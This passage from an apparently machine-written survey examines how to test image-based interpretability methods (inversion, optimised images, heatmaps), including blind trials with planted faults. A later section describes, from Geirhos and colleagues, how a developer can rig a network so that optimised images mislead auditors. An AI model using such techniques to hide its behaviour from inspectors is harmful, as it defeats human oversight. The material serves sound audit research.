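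Asking people whether a picture looks right is no substitute for testing whether it reflects how the network decided. Jia and colleagues also tested networks that detect flaws in photographs of manufactured objects, using a data set that outlines each flaw. The Vision Transformer's maps overlapped the flaws best (0.244, against 0.102 to 0.141 for the other three networks), but blanking out the pixels they marked changed the prediction least. A reviewer who judged the maps by whether they found the flaw would therefore have preferred the ones that least reflected how the network decided.

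The intervention test is to predict in writing, from the pictures alone, what removing or changing a feature will do to the decision margin, and then to make the change. The method fails if someone without the pictures could predict the result equally well. An attribution score that takes little compute sets a demanding standard. In GPT-2, Shu ranked the 768 channels of one layer's output without pictures, using activation times the gradient of the margin. Removing the top 32 lowered the margin by 0.567 on average, removing random groups of 32 left it almost unchanged, and removing the bottom 32 raised it by 0.564.

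The researcher must also choose the kinds of intervention in advance and try more than one. In the wafer audit, the Vision Transformer's maps, which track how attention passes information between patches, scored 0.221 when the researchers set pixels to zero. That was better than all three networks with Grad-CAM and far better than a random order (0.480). When the researchers blurred the pixels instead, the same maps scored 0.693, worse than two of the three networks with Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues suggest that the network can still recognise a small defect after it is blurred with its surroundings.

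### Testing what an inspector can do with it

A visualisation method must be tested on models with planted faults, because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary network. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that inputs and labels alone do not guarantee that anyone can recover which cues a model uses to make its predictions. In the test, reviewers who don't know which models are faulty try to find out. The method fails if they find no more faults with the images than without them, or if they flag sound models about as often as faulty ones.

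Researchers must state the *coverage* of their conclusion: which photographs, layers and features it applies to, how they chose them and how much of the representation the method leaves out. A claim fails this test if it goes beyond what they examined. The mistake can be hard to notice. When Shu let the software set itself up for an unfamiliar architecture, the software inverted a layer near the input instead of the intended final layer. The images were excellent, with a similarity of 0.947 to the photographs, so a user judging by quality would have taken them for evidence about the final layer.

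### Which claim needs which test

To show that a layer retains the snow, a method has to pass the tests on content, choice of feature and repeated runs. If it fails one of them, the snow in the image may have come from the decoder's training photographs or from the photograph's path through earlier layers. Scrambling the weights can't refute the claim that the layer retains the snow. The picture also doesn't have to pass through the earlier layers in the normal way, as long as it produces the right representation.

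A claim about what a feature responds to depends mainly on the prediction test, which should include photographs of sand and fog. If the evidence is a synthetic image, it also matters whether the network processes that image as it does ordinary ones. To say that the network learned this response, a researcher also needs the scrambled-weights test.

Only the intervention test directly checks whether a decision depended on snow. The two wolf classifiers share their early layers, so every test of the picture would give the same result for both.

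A method used as evidence of safety must be tested on faults deliberately planted in a model. It could do well on this test even if its images fail several of the easier ones, and an inspector would be right to use it for finding faults. But even a perfect score is little evidence that the method would find kinds of fault that nobody planted, so a safety claim must also state which kinds were tested.

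### How the methods stand

The table shows how six families of methods did on the tests. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed so far gives a result. A method that passed in one setting and failed in another has both marks. Coverage has no row because it is a property of each claim, not of a method.

| Test | Search | Trained decoders | Diffusion decoder | Reverse pass through the network | Optimised images | Text descriptions |
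|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled weights | Failed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Choice of feature | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed and failed | Passed | Passed |
| Content from the method | Failed | Passed and failed | Untested | Passed and failed | Failed | Failed |
| Repeated runs | Failed | Untested | Untested | Passed | Untested | Failed |
| Normal processing | Untested | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Does not apply |
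| Prediction | Untested | Passed and failed | Untested | Untested | Failed | Untested |
| Intervention | Untested | Passed | Untested | Passed | Passed | Passed and failed |
| Planted faults, found blind | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Images found by search depended on the choice of feature, since AlexNet's two groups of filters gave different kinds of picture. But He, Wang and Hopcroft got better reconstructions from untrained networks than from trained ones, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures stopped resembling photographs when they weakened the prior. Shu's searches produced nearly unrelated images from different random starts.

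Images from trained decoders change to match edits to the representation, as when Allakhverdov and colleagues used a matrix to swap colours. The image decoded from AlexNet kept a blue apple blue, but one of DETR's inverse modules hid noise that the representation contained. Swin recognised fewer than half of the images decoded from its own last stage. With Gu and colleagues' decoded edits, an automated judge did slightly better on most sets of photographs but worse on ImageNet with one encoder. The evidence that inversion passes the intervention test is thin, and rests on Rathjens and colleagues' correct guess, from inverse images, about which of two networks would cope better with recoloured photographs.

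Weakening different groups of features changed different regions of the images made by *FeatInv*, the diffusion decoder. However, the representations that *FeatInv*'s images produced had a similarity of only 0.40 to 0.61 to the representations the images were meant to depict.

The reverse-pass column combines Shu's two methods. Their images differ between channels, but on ResNet18 the images from source-grounded inversion depended on which photograph supplied the path. Changing the calibration photographs made little difference on that network, while on GPT-2 43% of the result fell on tokens that the state could not have used. The column passes the intervention test because of the adjoint paper, in which the tail in one cat's inverse images predicted which channels mattered for other cats of the breed.

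Optimised images helped people choose between photographs, so the images must have differed informatively between channels, but real photographs helped more. Without a prior, the search returns noise, and GoogLeNet processed the finished images much like unrelated photographs through two thirds of its layers. People shown MACO's images could better predict which partly covered copy of a photograph kept a label's score higher, although no group in that study saw photographs for comparison.

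Descriptions from Anthropic's natural language autoencoder changed from token to token within one prompt, but one named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Rewording a question moved the scores of activation oracles by up to ten points. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description changed the model's answers more than a random perturbation did. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that such tools did not improve predictions of how edits to a prompt would change behaviour.

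Twenty-two of the 48 cells are untested, including all of the last row. Casper and colleagues came closest to testing that row, using planted triggers, but their participants already knew which label was at fault.

### A blind trial

The last row would not be hard to fill. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether inverse images help inspectors catch classifiers that rely on snow. It trains 20 wolf classifiers and tosses a coin for each. If the coin lands heads, the training photographs show wolves on snow and huskies on grass. If it lands tails, they show each animal equally often on snow and on grass. The training is otherwise the same, so that the two groups differ only in the fault.

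Before handing the classifiers over, the laboratory confirms that each one has its intended fault. Mucsányi and colleagues describe suitable checks, such as changing the background, removing the animal, or mixing animals and backgrounds across classes. This step is important because only seven of 13 *AuditBench* models clearly showed their documented behaviour when researchers looked for it.

Reviewers then study each classifier's inverse images and call it faulty or sound. Because of the coin, a reviewer who learns nothing has a 50% chance of being right about each classifier however they guess, even if they call all 20 faulty. The chance of getting at least 15 right is

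$$\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}=\frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 2\%.$$

Reviewers who were guessing would get at least 14 right nearly 6% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark. A method that helps only somewhat could still miss it, because reviewers who judge three classifiers in four correctly would reach 15 only about 62% of the time. After a score of 13, it is therefore worth repeating the trial with more classifiers before giving up on the method.

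The effective sample size is 20, however many images the reviewers see. Jia and colleagues note the same limitation in their own results, which rest on 594 wafers per network but only three trained copies of each network. Their error bars show how much the scores vary between wafers, and training more copies might change the scores further.

A second group of reviewers judges the same classifiers with the same photographs and the same amount of time, but without inverse images. Both groups may run the classifiers on any pictures they like. If the second group also gets 16 right, the faults were easy to find by ordinary testing, and the first group's 16 is not evidence that the images helped.

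Suppose instead that the first group gets 16 right and the second 11. This lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups probably agree on most classifiers and only the ones where they differ are informative. Say the first group alone was right on six and the second group alone on one. If the images made no difference, each of those seven would be equally likely to favour either group, and a split of six to one or better for the images would happen 8 times in 128, or about 6% of the time. With 60 classifiers and the same proportions, the split would be 18 to three, and a split at least that good would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. Comparing the groups fairly therefore takes more classifiers than testing whether the first group reaches its pass mark.

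A third group could look at inverse images made from scrambled copies of the classifiers. If this group did as well as the first, the images would have helped only by making people look more carefully.

The laboratory should also report missed faults and false accusations separately. Suppose reviewers judge 20 classifiers, ten of them faulty, and catch nine of the faulty ones but also flag three sound ones. They get 16 right and pass. At the same rates, if they judged 10,000 classifiers of which only 100 rely on snow, they would flag 90 faulty ones and 2,970 sound ones, so 97% of the flags would be wrong. Only ten of the 6,940 they cleared would be faulty. Such a method is useful for choosing which classifiers to test further, but a flag is not enough to condemn one.

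All of this assumes that the developer isn't trying to mislead the inspector. Geirhos and colleagues built networks to show how a company could use optimised images to hide something from a regulator. In one, a small added classifier decides whether each input is a photograph or a synthetic image. The doctored unit copies a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and one that responds to doughnuts when it is synthetic. The search for an optimised image starts from noise, so the network treats every image along the way as synthetic, and the search produces an image of a doughnut. The added classifier was right 99.49% of the time, and using this method to rearrange the optimised images for the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

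Their other method needs no classifier. It adds units that stay silent on every training photograph and switch on only when activations exceed the levels that photographs produce. With these units added, all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 had nearly the same optimised image, and the network's accuracy did not change. The researchers conclude that optimised images are not a reliable tool for auditors who did not train the network.

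A search for an inverse image also feeds synthetic images to the network, so the same tricks could probably mislead it. A decoder runs the network only on photographs, so it would not trigger these tricks, though a determined developer might find others. If the images are meant for outside inspectors, a test of the method should also allow the people who plant the faults to hide them.

### If no method can pass everything

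One objection is that this standard is impossible to meet. No method in the table passes every test, and some of the tests conflict. For example, Fel and colleagues warn that an image that exposes a spurious cue may have to look unlike any natural one. Such an image would probably fail the test of normal processing, because the fault it reveals is abnormal.

The objection is not serious, because not every use of an image needs every test. Someone checking whether a layer still holds the colour of an apple can use a trained decoder without knowing whether its pictures would pass a blind trial, provided they try apples of unusual colours. Where two tests conflict, which one matters usually depends on the claim being made. An inspector looking for triggers can accept strange images because running the network on the suspected trigger will confirm or refute the suspicion.

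Images that have passed almost no tests can still suggest where to look. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it. If an image used this way is misleading, the result is a wasted experiment.

Jia and colleagues include this kind of partial use in a workflow for factories. The engineer first decides what the explanation is for, then measures the classifier's accuracy, then tests the heatmaps against random orderings and a second kind of intervention. If the heatmaps fail, the engineer works out why before choosing a restricted use, such as a quick visual review by a person.

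A method that passes a test on one network and one kind of image may also fail it on others. On the wafers, RISE was the best method the audit tried. It hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and records how the output changes, without looking inside the network. It scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks, well ahead of every heatmap made from the networks' internals. On the photographs of manufactured objects, it did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks where Grad-CAM was used, in one case by 0.886 to 0.413. A developer who wants to rely on a method's pictures therefore has to repeat the relevant tests on their own network and kind of photograph.
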